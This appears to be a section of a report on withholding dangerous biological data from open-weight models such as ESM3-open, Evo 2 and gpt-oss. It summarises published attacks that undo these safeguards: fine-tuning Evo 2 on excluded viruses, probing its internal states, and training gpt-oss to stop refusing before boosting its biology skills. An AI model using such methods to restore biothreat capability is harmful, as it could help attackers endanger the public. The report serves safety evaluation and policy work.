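Even if every developer sold only clean models to the public, differences between their filters could recreate the problem of the four facts. Suppose ten companies each remove 95% of the dangerous facts, leaving a random 5% in each model. Together the ten models would hold 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the facts. The real figure would probably be lower, because similar filters tend to miss similar documents, and a model may not learn a fact from a few missed documents.

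Developers could make it harder to rebuild a missing capability from several models by agreeing on which subjects to withhold and sharing their filters, so that their models lack the same facts. The agreement would have to include every developer capable of training a comparable model, because a single open-weight model trained on unfiltered data would give everyone access to the withheld subjects at that model's level of skill.

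## What developers have done with released models

Several developers have withheld dangerous data from models that anyone can download, and each chose what to leave out. The clearest cases are biological models, which train on proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text. Public databases record which organism a sequence comes from, so developers can identify viral sequences by their labels and don't need a classifier to judge the content of documents.

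### ESM3 and Evo 2

EvolutionaryScale offers its protein-design model, ESM3, in three sizes through an online service and has published the weights of a small version, ESM3-open. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed virus data from that version's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that handles protein functions.

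The developers then tested how well ESM3-open predicts the effects of mutations. According to Maiwald and colleagues' summary, its predictions became much worse for viral proteins and hardly changed for other proteins. The closest evidence on how easily someone could undo this comes from Maiwald and colleagues' own fine-tuning attack, which cost $80 and used an earlier protein model, ESM-2. The documented removal of viral data covers only ESM3-open, so it doesn't establish whether the models behind the online service trained on viruses.

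The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, as Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. The model predicted the DNA of the excluded viruses poorly. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and when the developers tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were "effectively random". They warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion.

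The developers also published the training data, so anyone can check that the viruses are missing. The data is better evidence of this than any test of the model's behaviour, but few developers of large models publish theirs.

Developers were probably sensible to exclude more than the viruses that infect people, as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues compared two data filters in protein models with 650 million weights. One removed human-infecting viruses, which made up 0.11% of the sequences, and the other removed all viruses and closely similar proteins, which made up 4.8%. The broader filter worsened predictions of viral proteins about 1.6 times as much and had almost no effect on predictions of other proteins.

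### Attempts to restore what Evo 2 lacks

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on genomes of human-infecting viruses and, as a control, another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. The table gives each version's median perplexity on the human-infecting viruses used for fine-tuning and on 12 others. The last column gives its score on a misuse-relevant prediction task about a virus absent from every version's training data; a score of 0.5 is chance.

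| Version of Evo 2 | Viruses used for fine-tuning | 12 other viruses | Prediction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.84 | 3.83 | about 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 | about 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 | 0.59 |

Guessing at random among DNA's four letters gives a perplexity of 4, so predictions for the 12 other viruses were still only a little better than guessing. The difference from the control was not statistically significant. The large improvement on the fine-tuning genomes may partly be memorisation. The score of 0.59 is better evidence that some general ability came back, though a specialised tool scored 0.8 on the same task. Black and colleagues also shortened the passages the model could process, to save computing, which may have led them to underestimate the recovery.

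Fine-tuning a model on some viruses improves its predictions more for their close relatives than for distant ones. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on several viral species and tested it on a close relative left out of the fine-tuning data. Its predictions for that relative quickly became as good as those for harmless DNA from its original training. On more distant relatives, it improved much less or not at all. Fine-tuning on a broad set of viruses raised the average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements of mutations from 0.034 to 0.164. This correlation was still weak, but much closer to that of models trained without a filter.

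Wei and colleagues also got useful predictions without changing Evo 2's weights, by training a small additional program to read its internal state. They conclude that the filtered model may already contain dual-use signals. But they trained that program on measurements of viral mutations, which may have supplied some of the knowledge. More of it could come from what Evo 2 learned about proteins from harmless organisms.

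The attack doesn't require an expert. In GovAI's case study, someone without a background in biology used a coding agent to fine-tune Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had excluded. The New York Times (2026) reported that Evo can't generate genomes of viruses that could threaten humans, but the developers' tests support this only for the model as released.

These tests can't show how much ability the exclusion removed, because nobody has trained a matching Evo 2 with the viruses included. Maiwald and colleagues did train matched pairs, but of protein models. Evo 2's poor predictions might partly reflect the difficulty of the subject, since even unfiltered ESM-2 models are relatively poor at predicting viral proteins.

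Average scores may also be the wrong measure of danger. Black and colleagues point out that failures matter less in misuse than in legitimate work, so a model that is usually wrong but occasionally produces a workable design could be more worrying than one would expect from its perplexity.

### gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models with downloadable weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, reusing the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from GPT-4o, an earlier model that it hosts itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) adds that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Much biology therefore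 remained in the training data.

Before the release, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to improve its biology skills while it used a web browser. The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and about as well as o3 on average in tests by the nonprofit SecureBio.

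OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also argued that other open models already came close to gpt-oss on most of the tests. Both points contributed to its decision to release the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison probably underestimates the other open models, because they didn't fine-tune those models in the same way.

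OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was unusually demanding, but it measured the finished model's ability, not how much the filter contributed to safety. The model could also use a browser to look up what it had never learned, which makes the filter's contribution even harder to measure. O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering by training matched models with and without it, which OpenAI didn't report doing for gpt-oss.

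Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts to biology data. After they trained o4-mini not to refuse, the two models did about equally well on biology. The researchers take this as a sign that filtering brought no easy gains, but also that an attacker might benefit little from training gpt-oss on more biology text.

Halving the data had no visible effect, which isn't surprising. A fact that appeared 2,000 times would still appear 1,000 times, and in experiments with small models, accuracy on invented facts levelled off at about that number. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites the comparison as a case of ineffective filtering, but the comparison mainly tests the halving. If o4-mini's training data went through the same filters, the comparison can't measure their effect.

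### What other developers disclose

The same paper surveys the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models with open weights, one from each organisation, as of October 2025.

| Documentation on curating data for safety | Models |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite-3.3 (IBM) |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (NVIDIA), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) |
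| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep (LG), LLaDA-8B, GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) |

These categories measure only the length of the documentation. Some passages are about later safety training instead of pretraining, and model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. A developer that mentions no filtering may still have filtered its data. Only OpenAI reported fine-tuning its model as an attacker would.

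Cryptography could in principle let a developer prove that it excluded certain data without revealing the rest. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says such proofs would take far too much computation for training runs with trillions of data points. Even a valid proof wouldn't show that the list of excluded documents was complete.

Not all developers of biological models exclude dangerous viruses from their training data. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model built specifically to study viruses, and its training data included some that infect humans. The developers judged the risk to be low, partly because viruses that infect humans made up only 0.2% of the training viruses.

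An absence of known misuse would be weak evidence that exclusion works. People run open models on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them, and the larger gpt-oss model alone had over 3 million downloads a month. Serious attacks are also rare with or without a filter. Suppose a filter cuts the chance of an attack in a given year tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The chance of a year without an attack then rises only from 99.9% to 99.99%, so one such year is barely any evidence that the filter works.

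### Different versions for vetted and ordinary users

A company that keeps its weights private can vet users and give them access to different models or different permissions. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues described this as established practice, alongside refusal training and classifiers. But these controls apply to whole models and accounts, so a user gets either everything the stronger model can do or a model that is weaker at everything.

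A trusted-access programme for biology or cybersecurity doesn't require partitioned training data. It could give vetted users the same weights with fewer refusals and looser classifiers, or access to a larger model. The ordinary version is guaranteed to lack the dangerous knowledge only if the developer trained it without the dangerous data. Restricting requests is easier than partitioning the data. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that the web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, doesn't accept certain viral proteins. Blocking these requests doesn't change the model's weights.

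Users can't easily tell whether a model lacks knowledge or is refusing to share it. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, and a user who tested only that version could have mistaken the refusal for ignorance. After Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model, it scored above the human experts, though some of that gain came from new skills.

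Anthropic has not applied GRAM, the method that gives each dangerous subject its own removable module, to any of its production models, and says it is not sure it ever will. The work is preliminary, and some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

The statement doesn't settle whether Anthropic trained its Fable and Mythos models on different data, because Anthropic could have filtered the text for one of them without using modules. Anthropic writes that companies today limit access to dual-use capabilities through classifiers and refusal training, which suggests that the models differ in their safeguards instead.

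### Controlling the data at its source

If fine-tuning can restore what a filter removed, restricting the data needed for fine-tuning may protect more than filtering alone. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed such restrictions for data on dangerous pathogens in 2026. Maiwald and colleagues say their results are encouraging for such controls, because removing some viral families mainly weakened predictions for those families. Restricting data on a few families might therefore have little effect on models for the rest of virology.

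The restrictions would have to cover groups of related viruses, because tests by Wei and colleagues imply that withholding a single species achieves little when data on its close relatives remain available. Harmless data can also restore part of the ability that filtering removes. Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, and its average correlation for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model, but only 33% on a second set of viral measurements.

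A greater difficulty is that most of the relevant sequences are already public, including those that Black and colleagues used. Nobody can recall the existing copies, so new controls would mainly protect data that researchers have not yet published.

In October 2026 Maiwald and colleagues still described these controls as proposals. Hanke, who worked with Black on fine-tuning Evo 2, praised its developers in The New York Times for excluding viruses even though they had no guidance. The US National Institutes of Health had just announced a policy that would bar certain high-risk experiments. The policy might reduce the amount of dangerous new data, but it wouldn't restrict who can train a model on sequences that are already public.

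Restricting data also makes outside scrutiny harder. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that proprietary or state-controlled datasets can leave outsiders unsure what a model can do. Outsiders can verify Evo 2's exclusion because its developers published the training data. A system of restricted data would need to give independent evaluators access so they could make the same check.
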